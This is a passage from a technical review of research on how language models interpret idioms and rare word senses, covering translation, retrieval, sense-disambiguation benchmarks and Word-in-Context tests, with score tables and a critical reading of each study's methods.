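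That is surprising if frequency strengthens the figurative default. The researchers suggest that models have been trained on both meanings of common expressions and default to the literal one. The way frequency was counted may also contribute. The counts include both literal and figurative uses, so an expression may be common because people often use it literally. The literal meaning would then be the default, and a model that preferred it would be following ordinary usage.

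The researchers also measured how probable each sentence was according to the model, by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\left(y^{(t)} \mid y^{(<t)}\right)$$

The Llama models did better on more probable sentences, especially literal ones. For the Flan-T5 models, the correlation was weak or reversed. Mi and colleagues read these results as a warning that familiarity with a sentence is not the same as understanding it. But a sentence whose words strongly predict each other, such as one about an old locomotive that "blows off steam", is both more probable and clearer in meaning, so the Llama results could reflect either a preference for familiar sentences or successful use of their context.

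### Translation systems with a literal default

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 512 sets of three English texts, with GPT-4's help, to test translation systems on idioms in context (*That was the last straw, we need more*). Each set has an ambiguous fragment, a sentence that makes it figurative and a sentence that makes it literal. For instance, a request for promotion "fell between the cracks" during a restructuring, while a small toy "fell between the cracks" of a wooden floor.

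Two crowdworkers labelled every full sentence. Lee and colleagues kept a literal sentence only if both workers labelled it literal, but kept a figurative one if at least one worker labelled it figurative. They required less agreement for figurative sentences because GPT-4 was far more reliable at writing them, which matches what happened with DICE.

They compared two translation models, NLLB and Opus MT, with two general language models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Google's PaLM 2. The translation models were trained on large collections of translated sentences, while the general models were given a plain instruction to translate. For 50 of the sets, one native speaker each of Chinese, Korean, Hebrew and Yoruba judged whether the translations were figurative or literal.

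Given only the ambiguous fragment, the translation models produced a figurative translation 4% to 20% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 28% to 46% of the time, depending on the language. ChatGPT's rate varied most, from 62% in Chinese to 6% in Yoruba.

The default meaning depends on the system and the task as well as the idiom. Translating word by word yields the literal meaning, and a system must have learned the idiom to produce the figurative one. So ChatGPT can default to the figurative meaning of an English expression when translating into Chinese and to the literal meaning of the same expression when translating into Yoruba.

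The full sentences show whether context could change these choices. Lee and colleagues translated the fragment and both sentences, and measured how much of the fragment's translation reappeared in each of the other two. If $p_a$, $p_\ell$ and $p_f$ are the translations of the ambiguous, literal and figurative texts, the sensitivity score is

$$\left|\,\text{contained}(p_a, p_\ell) - \text{contained}(p_a, p_f)\,\right|$$

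A system that translates the idiom the same way in every context scores near zero. ChatGPT and PaLM 2 generally scored higher than the translation models. But the score also rises when a translation changes towards the wrong meaning, so the native speakers' judgements are better evidence. The speakers found that the language models used the meaning that fit the sentence much more often, while NLLB and Opus MT tended to translate idioms literally regardless of context. The language models' advantage was smaller in languages with less training data.

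Two later studies suggest that idioms remained difficult for machine translation, although neither pairs literal with figurative contexts. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked 900 translations from nine systems and found errors in 28% of those by GPT-4, the best system. The usual automatic quality scores agreed poorly with people's ratings. According to *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), most automatic scorers, especially older and smaller ones, score literal translations of idioms higher than idiomatic ones. A developer who relied on such scores could reward a system for missing the figurative meaning.

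### What an example sentence adds

Context can also help when a model doesn't know an idiom well. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 64,000 idioms in six languages and asked models to pick the correct meaning from five options. They asked each question three times with the options in a different order, and a model had to be right every time. Guessing would achieve this less than 1% of the time. For five of the languages, they asked the questions both with and without a sentence containing the idiom.

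| Model | English, no sentence | English, with sentence | Korean, no sentence | Korean, with sentence | Turkish, no sentence | Turkish, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.53 | 95.22 | 75.93 | 92.42 | 71.24 | 90.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.10 | 95.76 | 57.93 | 83.73 | 63.06 | 88.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.86 | 93.85 | 51.46 | 82.14 | 37.34 | 69.21 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 82.43 | 92.77 | 52.78 | 82.81 | 47.95 | 75.15 |

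The sentence helped every model in every language, and it helped most where the model knew the fewest idioms. A separate test by Kim and colleagues supports this reading. They checked whether models could supply the last word of an idiom, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96.44% of the English idioms it could complete and 90.42% of those it couldn't. It evidently drew on memory but didn't need to have memorised the exact wording.

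These gains show that models extract information from context, but not that context can override a default interpretation. The question always asks for the idiomatic meaning, so a model never has to use the sentence to reject that meaning. It may not even have to combine the sentence with the idiom. The wrong options are meanings of other idioms, and a model could often rule them out because they don't fit the sentence.

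### Searching by meaning

A search engine faces a similar problem when a query contains an idiom. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models that search by comparing text embeddings. Its collection has 100 short documents for each of 107 idioms: 40 use the expression literally, 20 figuratively, and 40 express the figurative meaning in other words. A query that uses "break the ice" in its social sense should retrieve the last two groups, including documents about easing tension, but not those about frozen water.

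The main score is the share of correct documents among the top 60 results for a figurative query or the top 40 for a literal one. With ordinary sentence embeddings, no model scored above 37.5%. Adding an instruction that pointed out the idiom raised scores by 11 points on average. Averaging only the vectors of the idiom's words, much as Pham and colleagues did for their phrases, raised them by 12 points. Doing both raised them by 22 points, and the best result was 59.1%.

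Suppose a program ignores meaning and returns all 60 documents that contain the idiom, in random order. It scores 67% on a literal query, for which 40 of the documents are correct, and 33% on a figurative query, for which 20 are correct. Its average of 50% is higher than most of the embedding models scored, even with both improvements.

Golan Hashiloni and colleagues attribute the poor results to matching by wording and topic. Scores this far below 50% suggest that topic matters more, since a model that closely matched the idiom's wording would have done better. Each idiom appears in ten subject areas, from medicine to sport, so a medical query can easily retrieve medical documents about other idioms. The improvement from using only the idiom's own vectors fits this explanation.

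### The figurative preference in newer models

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the figurative preference persists. Its dataset, MIDI, covers 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, though not English. Native speakers wrote a figurative sentence for every idiom and a literal one where the language allowed it (about 80% of idioms). GPT-5 drafted short dialogues of both kinds, and the native speakers corrected or rewrote them.

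A model reads the sentence or dialogue, then chooses what the phrase means from four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. Almheiri and colleagues also asked the question with no context and only the figurative and literal meanings as options, which directly measures the model's default interpretation.

| Model | Chooses figurative, no context | Right in figurative contexts | Right in literal contexts |
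|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 96.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7 | 84.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1 | 76.3 | 45.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 48.9 | 50.8 | 64.4 |

The preference for figurative meanings persists in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as in smaller models. It was strongest in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the three languages with the most training data. In these languages, GPT-5.2 was right in 97.0% of figurative contexts but only 35.2% of literal ones. More exposure to an idiom in training may make its usual meaning harder to override.

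Context made both models more likely to choose the literal meaning, but they still didn't choose it in nearly half of the literal contexts. Gemini chose it 10.3% of the time without context and 50.8% of the time in literal contexts, even though it had two more options with context. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 22.6% to 53.2%.

Almheiri and colleagues suggest that too strong a figurative bias harms literal understanding, but the results across models support this only weakly. Mixtral, which had no clear default, did best on literal uses but was right on only about half of the figurative ones. Among the three models with the strongest bias, those with a larger bias scored lower on literal uses, but their scores differ by less than three points.

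Faulty questions don't explain the gap. Native speakers answered the questions for a tenth of the idioms in nine languages, and were right in 97% of the figurative cases and 89% of the literal ones. On the same questions, Gemini was right in 95% and 59%. People also did worse on literal uses, but by much less than Gemini.

A known flaw particularly affects the literal scores. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so the literal option sometimes doesn't quite match the separate literal sentence. This happens mainly in Japanese, where people were right about only 80% of the literal uses. In Russian, people were right about 98% of them and Gemini was right about 30%, and Gemini did no better with dialogues than with sentences. The mismatch can't explain a gap that large, even with only about 40 literal questions in the Russian sample.

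These results seem to conflict with DICE, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B showed no figurative preference two years earlier. The two tests use different languages and different questions. DICE's question is whether an expression is figurative or literal, which makes it clear that a literal reading is possible. MIDI's question is what the phrase means, and a model may treat that as a request for the dictionary meaning, despite an instruction to use the context. Native speakers saw the same question and mostly weren't misled by it. Using DICE's question with MIDI's sentences would show how much of the preference depends on the question's wording. Seeing how the two meanings compete before a model answers requires tracing its internal processing, as *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does.

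All of these tests place the deciding words close to the idiom. *MWE-ECL* (2026) places them up to about 128,000 tokens away, in 50 English and 20 Chinese cases split evenly between literal and figurative meanings. Models sometimes kept to the idiom's usual meaning even when they could still recover the distant information that contradicted it. The English cases deliberately favour idioms with a strongly preferred figurative meaning, so distance may matter less for expressions whose usual meaning is weaker.

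## Choosing a rare sense from a list

Single words have default meanings just as idioms do, and researchers can estimate how strong a word's default ought to be by counting how often each sense occurs. Take a word with a frequent sense $A$ and a rare sense $B$, in a context $c$. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on new evidence, a reader should weigh the two senses like this:

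$$\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(c \mid A)}{P(c \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the frequency of sense $A$ divided by the frequency of sense $B$. The second is how much better the context fits $A$ than $B$. In the Wikipedia test sentences for "pitcher", the baseball player is about 216 times as common as the container. If a reader learns from one of these sentences only that someone admired the pitcher, they should choose the player. If the pitcher is full of lemonade, the second fraction is close to zero, so they should choose the container even though it is much rarer.

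So it is reasonable to prefer the frequent sense when the context is weak, but a mistake to keep it when the context rules it out. Rare senses test for that mistake directly, because a model can get them right only if it gives the context more weight than the frequencies. But such a test also penalises sensible readers, who will choose the frequent sense when the context doesn't settle the meaning.

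### The hardEN and 42D test sets

In 2022, Maru and colleagues released two sets of difficult items labelled with WordNet senses. The first, hardEN, has 476 items that a group of earlier systems, trained on hand-labelled sentences, all got wrong. The second, 42D, has 370 items from 42 subject areas. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) describes both sets and reports scores for 16 prompted language models.

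Philippov and colleagues point out that the right answer in 42D is never WordNet's first sense. WordNet lists senses roughly by frequency, so always choosing the first one scores zero. This makes 42D a better test than hardEN of whether context can overcome a default. An item may be in hardEN because its sense is rare, but also because two definitions hardly differ or the official label is wrong.

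Meconi and colleagues gave each model a sentence, the target word and its WordNet definitions, and asked it to pick the correct one. The last three systems in the table are specialised and supervised. All scores are F1, out of 100.

| System | 4,917 ordinary items | hardEN | 42D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 45.6 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 39.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
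| Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.0 | 41.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3 | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 7.4 | 56.6 |
| ESCHER | 81.6 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| BEM | 79.5 | 0.0 | 53.2 |

GPT-4o scored only 5.5 points lower on 42D than on the ordinary items, even though the first sense was always wrong. ConSeC, which did slightly better than GPT-4o on the ordinary items, lost 26.4 points. The supervised systems seem to depend much more than GPT-4o does on the frequent sense being right. Some of their loss could also come from unfamiliar subjects, but this can't be checked because 42D has no items from the same subjects in which the first sense is correct.

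The comparison on hardEN is less fair. ESCHER and BEM scored zero, most likely because they were among the systems whose failures defined the set. ConSeC got about 35 items right, so it probably wasn't one of them. Outside the hard items, ConSeC beat GPT-4o by 88.5 to 85.0. Phi-3.5-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3 on hardEN, even though DeepSeek-V3 is far larger and scored 11 points higher on ordinary items. Faulty labels could produce this result, since a wrong label is one reason every system might miss an item.

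### How an expert compares

Meconi and colleagues also gave 400 of the ordinary items to an expert in word meaning, who scored 91.25 against GPT-4o's 82.5. The expert didn't take hardEN or 42D, so there is no human score for rare senses.

A second expert classified the errors without knowing whether GPT-4o or the first expert had made them. Of GPT-4o's 70 errors, 25 were serious and 45 involved fine distinctions between senses. The first expert made 35 errors, of which only two were serious. GPT-4o therefore made a serious error on about one item in 16, compared with one in 200 for the first expert.

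In some of these errors, the model picks a rarer meaning when the default one is correct. In one sentence, a stranger deep in thought "started to cross the street", and GPT-4o chose the definition of "start" about jumping in surprise.

Models did much better when they explained a word in their own words. An expert rated 96% of GPT-4o's explanations as good on a sample of the ordinary items and 97.3% on a sample from 42D. The 42D percentages fit a sample of only 37 items, which would mean GPT-4o was right on 36 and Llama 3.3 70B on 31. GPT-4o's result is still far above the 76.8 it scored when choosing from the list. It may therefore have understood many of the 42D sentences it got wrong but had trouble matching the meaning to WordNet's wording. An explanation is also easier to get right because it doesn't have to distinguish between two similar definitions.

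### Corrected labels and the scores of 2026

By 2026, models had become accurate enough for wrong labels to distort the results. Philippov and colleagues therefore built lexEN, a corrected version of the 4,917 ordinary items. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and picked the 363 items on which at least six variants disagreed with the official label. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each item without seeing the official label.

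A sense became the label if at least two of the three lexicographers chose it. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The researchers removed the other 56 items because at least two lexicographers found no answer possible or because all three gave different answers. That left 4,861 items.

Some of the old labels gave a word's default meaning when the context called for another. In one sentence, American companies won stakes in two of ten "auctioned fields", and the old label for "field" was enclosed farmland, its first sense in WordNet. All three lexicographers chose a region with something valuable underground, and so did GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Under the old label, these models had been marked wrong for using the context.

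The researchers scored 57 models in 192 runs. GPT-5.5 came first with 95.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 94.9%. The differences among these three are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Phi-4 Mini had the lowest score on the main leaderboard, 64.0%, slightly above the 61.6% of the first-sense rule.

GPT-5.5 chose the items to review, so a label could change only if most GPT-5.5 variants had disagreed with it. This probably favours language models in general, but it doesn't seem to have favoured GPT-5.5 alone. The new labels raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, and they raised the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items had been selected, by 3.3 points.

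Better labels also explain only part of the progress since GPT-4o. On the old labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.1%, about ten points above GPT-4o on nearly the same items. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that the best models have reached the level of the 2025 human expert on ordinary items.

### Agreement among the lexicographers

The lexicographers often disagreed about the 363 contested items. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people after allowing for chance, was 0.537. It is defined as

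$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs of people who agree and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance. The three pairs of lexicographers agreed on 57.3%, 46.8% and 59.0% of the items, an average of 54.4%. Chance agreement works out at only about 1.5%, because the calculation puts the senses of all the words into one long list:

$$\frac{0.544 - 0.015}{1 - 0.015} \approx 0.537$$

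Counting only the senses of the word in question as possible answers raises chance agreement and lowers the measure to 0.43. Agreement was moderate at best under either calculation. It would be higher on a random sample, since these items were reviewed because strong models disputed their labels.

Philippov and colleagues then merged related senses, using groups from their own dictionary project for language learners. Kappa rose to 0.740, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 contested items that remained in lexEN rose from 66.1% to 87.0%. Merging senses can only raise accuracy, so they also merged them at random into groups of the same sizes. For the three leading models, the dictionary groups added 19 to 22 points, compared with 9 to 10 for the random groups. With the dictionary groups, the models also agreed with the lexicographers about as well as the lexicographers agreed with each other.

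### What an overall score implies about rare senses

An overall score isn't a rare-sense score, and the lexEN study doesn't split the language models' results by sense frequency. The overall scores do guarantee, however, that GPT-5.5 is right on at least 88% of the items where the first-sense rule fails. With merged senses, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 1.3% of all items and the rule on 23.4%, which raises that minimum to

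$$\frac{23.4 - 1.3}{23.4} \approx 94\%$$

So GPT-5.5 rarely gives the default meaning when a clearly different sense is correct. For GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on 7.7% of the items, the same calculation guarantees only that it was right on at least 67% of the items where the rule fails. But those items include many second and third senses that are quite common, so a model could do well on them and still miss senses that occur once in several hundred uses.

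The order of the options could also help a model, because the main lexEN prompt lists a word's senses from most to least frequent. A model could favour the first option without knowing anything about the word. When the researchers shuffled the list for five model configurations, accuracy fell by only 0.23 points on average. Models still chose the same sense about 95% of the time when it moved to a different place in the list.

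This rules out much reliance on position. Philippov and colleagues also take it as evidence that the models weren't relying on frequency, but shuffling can't detect a learned preference for the usual sense. A model that had learned from ordinary text which sense is usual would choose that sense wherever it appeared in the list. The models' accuracy is better evidence against a strong preference. Small models depend more on the order. In the 2025 tests by Meconi and colleagues, shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by one point and Llama 3.2 1B's by 16.

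All these scores also depend on the model being given the possible senses, so it doesn't have to think of the rare sense itself or notice when the right one is missing. In one of the removed items, someone wished that political leaders were "mute". WordNet's only sense for the adjective was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to answer. A reader can easily tell that the person wants the leaders to choose to keep quiet, but a model gets no credit on lexEN for understanding this.

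### Default senses when context is weak

The study of "may" and "must" comes closest to varying the strength of the context. In a mostly written sample of American English, "may" expresses likelihood in 83% of its uses and "must" expresses obligation in 84%. A rational reader should therefore take "must" as a statement of likelihood only if the context fits that sense more than five times as well as it fits obligation.

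*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* tested whether models' vectors separate the senses. For each sense, the researchers averaged a model's vectors for the verb over example sentences. They then assigned each new use to the sense with the closer average. The table shows the percentage of uses assigned correctly.

| Model and material | "may", likelihood (frequent) | "may", permission (rare) | "must", obligation (frequent) | "must", likelihood (rare) |
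|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentence alone | 99 | 26 | 99 | 8 |
| GPT-2, with context | 95 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Pythia 6.9B, sentence alone | 99 | 27 | 98 | 19 |
| Pythia 6.9B, with context | 100 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| RoBERTa, sentence alone | 99 | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| RoBERTa, with context | 100 | 100 | 93 | 95 |

GPT-2 and Pythia strongly preferred the frequent sense in isolated sentences, but this preference almost disappeared after a sentence that pointed to one meaning. The sentences with and without context came from different datasets, so context isn't the only difference between them. But the researchers also tested the same sentences, taken from conversations with children, with earlier utterances added, and GPT-2's accuracy on "must" used to express likelihood rose from 26% to 75%.

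RoBERTa hardly needed the extra context, probably because it reads the words on both sides of the verb. GPT-2 and Pythia read from left to right, so their vector for "must" contains no information about the words after it. Those words often help, as "be" does in "must be tired". When the sentence stands alone, the vector may reflect little more than the subject and the verb, in which case the frequent sense is the best guess.

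The researchers also measured surprisal, which is higher the less a model expects a word:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log P(w \mid \text{context})$$

The researchers used the 160 items with helpful context, which pair the same target sentence with contexts for each sense. The larger models assigned a higher probability to "may" after a context about likelihood, and to "must" after one about obligation. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the frequent senses.

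But on the same items, the vectors of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa fitted the correct sense at least 90% of the time, including for the rare senses. The models assigned higher probability to each verb in its usual role, but still represented the other meaning when the context required it. Surprisal can therefore reveal a preference for frequent uses that doesn't cause misreading. The largest of the seven models has only 6.9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how current models would behave.

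### Training that strengthens the default

There is also evidence that some models keep the frequent sense even when the context is enough to rule it out. In *BALANCER*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) trained small models first to infer meanings from context, then to select a sense from a list. The training data included SemCor, where frequent senses dominate. The table shows F1 scores before and after.

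| Model | Ordinary items | hardEN | 42D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 66.1 → 76.2 | 34.2 → 10.4 | 47.1 → 23.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.8 → 76.2 | 34.5 → 12.6 | 62.9 → 29.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.5 → 76.6 | 29.4 → 17.6 | 43.2 → 35.6 |

The training improved every model's score on ordinary items but lowered it on both difficult sets. Someone who looked only at the ordinary scores would have thought the models had become better at using context.

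The fall on hardEN isn't surprising, since the set consists of items that similarly trained systems got wrong. The fall on 42D is more informative. Before the training, Gemma chose the right sense for 62.9% of the items, so the context must have been sufficient for many of them. After the training, at least 33% of all the items went from right to wrong. Sumanathilaka and colleagues blame overfitting to the dominant senses, which is the most likely explanation, but they don't report which senses the models chose instead.

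An experiment by Philippov and colleagues also supports this. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 sense labels in SemCor, and it disagreed with 21.3% of them. The share of words labeled with their first sense fell from 73.7% to 68.1%, which suggests that the original annotators had sometimes chosen the first sense by default. They then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on the new labels and changed nothing else.

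On older test sets labelled by people, the retrained systems gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on items where the first sense was wrong and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points where it was right. BEM gained 23 points on 42D. Since only the training labels had changed, much of the older systems' preference for the first sense must have come from those labels, rather than from a fixed limit on what the systems could learn from context.

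### Giving every sense the same number of examples

Sumanathilaka and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that giving more examples of some senses in a prompt also led models to favour those senses. Their new system, BALANCER, is designed to prevent this without retraining the model that makes the final choice.

BALANCER first discards senses that clearly don't fit the sentence. It then searches the web for two example uses of each remaining English sense, checks that no sense is short of examples and replaces any that are faulty. The final model sees the examples but can't search the web itself. On hardEN, this raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 39.5 to 67.0. The researchers also compared different kinds of examples on 42D:

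| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Unbalanced examples from SemCor | 70.3 | 61.4 |
| Web examples, not checked or corrected | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| Complete BALANCER system | 86.0 | 81.6 |

Both models found the right sense more often with just the sentence and the definitions than with unbalanced examples added. The examples must have drawn them away from answers that the context already supported.

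The gain from the complete system is harder to attribute to balance because BALANCER also shortens the list of senses and supplies better examples. A good example can clarify a terse WordNet definition whether the sense is rare or common. A test that isolates the effect of balance would keep the list and example quality the same and vary only how many examples each sense gets.

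## Judging whether two uses have the same meaning

In the Word-in-Context (WiC) test, a model must decide whether a word means the same in two sentences, without being given a list of senses. Early generative models did badly at this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 worked examples in its prompt, while guessing would score 50%. The same model scored 80.1% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

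GPT-3 also seemed weak at other tasks that compare two sentences, such as deciding whether one paraphrases the other. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report that the GPT-3 researchers suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause and suggested training an equally large model that reads in both directions. Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, did no better than chance at judging whether two uses had the same meaning when given one example. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, beat chance without a major change of design. Training it took about five times as much computation as training the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models.

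*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) reports that PaLM still scored only 64.6%. The much smaller BERT had already reached 65.5%. Having PaLM write out its reasoning did not improve its score on XL-WiC, the multilingual version.

Some of these scores depended heavily on the format. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) compared the probabilities that its model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The model scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. The paper lists GPT-3's score without examples as 0%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so GPT-3's replies probably didn't match the accepted answers.

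A model can score near 50% by guessing or by giving the same answer to nearly every item, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

Hayashi used WiC in 2024 and 2025 to test newer models, proprietary and open. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) looked into why the task remains hard for models that are good at choosing a word's sense from a list. They suspected that the models could interpret the words but lacked a standard for how different two uses had to be to count as different meanings.

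### What a list of senses adds

Zhou and colleagues tested a large and a small model from each of three open families: Llama 3, Mistral, and versions of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. All six were out by early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

The coarse test has 2,798 pairs of sentences from Loureiro and colleagues' Wikipedia dataset of twenty nouns. Each noun's senses are very different, as with a bank for money and a river bank. The fine test has 1,185 pairs of WordNet example sentences covering 924 words. One of its "different" pairs is "room for improvement" and "room to pass". Each test has almost equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs.

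The researchers built the fine test because models may have seen the original WiC in training. But WordNet's examples are public too. In *WiC = TSV = WSD*, Hauer and Kondrak had scored 76.1% on the original benchmark by finding both sentences in WordNet for about half of the items and guessing the rest. The new pairings make memorisation harder without ruling it out, although the models' low scores suggest that it didn't help them much.

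Each model answered with and without a list of the word's possible senses. It also answered with and without written reasoning, in which it stated the word's meaning in each sentence before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent. The coarse scores give each of the twenty nouns equal weight.

| Added to the prompt | Coarse, average | Coarse, best model | Fine, average | Fine, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
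| Nothing | 74.9 | 86.3 | 67.7 | 75.1 |
| Written reasoning | 78.5 | 89.3 | 66.8 | 75.2 |
| List of senses | 81.0 | 94.1 | 71.9 | 80.4 |
| List and reasoning | 84.9 | 96.1 | 71.4 | 79.3 |

The list raised the average on both tests, but written reasoning helped only on the coarse one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when the senses are close, written reasoning leads a model to treat small differences between the two sentences as differences in meaning.

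The list shows a model how finely to divide the word's meanings, but as the researchers acknowledge, it also supplies information about the word. A model that had never seen "java" used for coffee or a programming language would benefit from the list for that reason alone. Adding the list also comes with a small change in the question, from whether the word refers to "the same meaning" in the two sentences to whether its meaning is "similar". The looser wording could by itself encourage a few more "same" answers.

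The smallest Mistral model did not benefit from the list when it also wrote out its reasoning. Its score on the coarse test fell from 73.0% to 61.5%.

### Is comparing two uses an extra difficulty?

The same models chose the right sense in a single sentence 92.7% of the time on average, with a list of senses and written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues take the gap between this and the 84.9% on WiC as a sign that WiC adds difficulty beyond choosing a sense. But a WiC item has two sentences, so a model has two chances to choose the wrong sense, and some of the gap would appear even if comparing the senses added no errors.

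Hauer and Kondrak argue that WiC, word sense disambiguation (WSD) and the task of checking whether a given sense fits a given sentence are equivalent, because a system that can solve one can be used to solve the others. A WSD system can solve a WiC item by choosing the word's sense in each sentence and answering "same" if the two senses match. A WiC system can do WSD by comparing the sentence with an example of each possible sense and choosing the sense whose example gets the answer "same".

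Suppose a system chooses the right sense with probability $p$, a word has $k$ senses, and mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong senses. The chance of landing on any particular wrong sense is then $q = (1-p)/(k-1)$. If half of the pairs have the same sense, the expected accuracy on WiC is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[p^2 + (k-1)q^2\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\Big[1 - 2pq - (k-2)q^2\Big]$$

The first bracket covers the pairs with the same sense. The system gets such a pair right when both choices are right, or when it makes the same mistake twice. The second bracket covers the pairs with different senses, which the system gets wrong only if it chooses the same sense for both uses. Its answer for these pairs is often correct even after a wrong choice, because two different wrong senses still give the answer "different".

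Hauer and Kondrak tried this on English pairs from MCL-WiC, whose words had an average of 4.73 senses. They used ESCHER, which chose the right sense 80.1% of the time. The formula predicted 77.9% accuracy at judging whether two uses had the same meaning, and judgments based on ESCHER's choices were right 78.5% of the time.

The nouns in Zhou and colleagues' coarse test have 2.65 senses on average. The table shows the formula's result for each model's accuracy on single sentences. It also shows the scores when the researchers had the models choose a sense for each sentence separately and compared the choices automatically. All the scores are for prompts with written reasoning.

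| Model | One sentence | Predicted for pairs | Pairs, separate choices | Pairs, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.0 | 95 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 95.2 | 93 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 93.7 | 90 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91.4 | 87 | 87.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1 | 85 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.2 | 84 | 82.3 | 61.5 |
| Average | 92.7 | 89 | 89.1 | 84.9 |

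Both choices would be right about 86% of the time on average, and answers that are right by luck raise the predicted score to 89%. The models also scored 89% when they chose the senses separately. When they answered directly, the two 70-billion-parameter models matched or beat their predicted scores, three others fell two or three points short, and Mistral 7B fell 23 points short.

So nearly half of the gap comes from making two choices, and most of the rest comes from Mistral 7B. Without that model, the direct answers average 89.5% and the predictions 90%. Comparing two uses seems to reduce the other five models' accuracy very little once they have the list. Mistral 7B could choose senses reasonably well, but not when it also had to compare two uses in a longer prompt.

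The evidence for the reverse, that a WiC system can do WSD, is weaker. Hauer and Kondrak took a system that was right on 88% of WiC items and had it judge every sense of each word in a set of 455. They reasoned that a single mistake could make it choose the wrong sense, so with about 8.5 senses per word they expected it to be right $0.88^{8.5} \approx 34\%$ of the time. It scored 47.9%, which they take as evidence that the two tasks are equivalent. But they chose the sense with the highest score even when the system had answered "same" for several senses or for none, so it could be right despite mistakes, and the 34% estimate was too low.

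The system's separate judgements were much less consistent than 88% accuracy implies. At that accuracy, it would have answered "same" for the correct sense alone in about a third of cases, but it did so in only 38 out of 455, or 8%. One likely reason is that the system had trained on ordinary sentences, while the researchers had to make up test examples stating that the word "in this context means" a given definition.

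Training results also suggest that Word-in-Context (WiC) and word sense disambiguation have much in common. In *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models* (2026), training an encoder model on both tasks together improved its WiC performance or left it unchanged.

### The direction of the errors

A model that gives a word its default meaning in every sentence would answer "same" every time, so it would get all the same-sense pairs right and all the different-sense pairs wrong.

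Zhou and colleagues' models made the opposite error. On the coarse test, without a list or written reasoning, they were right on 94.0% of the different-sense pairs but only 55.8% of the same-sense pairs. With both, they were right on 95.4% of the different-sense pairs and 73.8% of the same-sense pairs.

The models wrongly answered "different" for 44% of same-sense pairs, and occasional use of a word's default meaning doesn't explain this either. A model could make this error if it used the default meaning in only one of two sentences that share a rare sense. But it would then also answer "same" for some different-sense pairs, and the models made that mistake only 6% of the time. If a word has two senses and a model uses the default meaning in 6% of the rare uses, it will wrongly answer "different" for about 11% of the pairs in which both uses are rare, and for hardly any other same-sense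 pairs.

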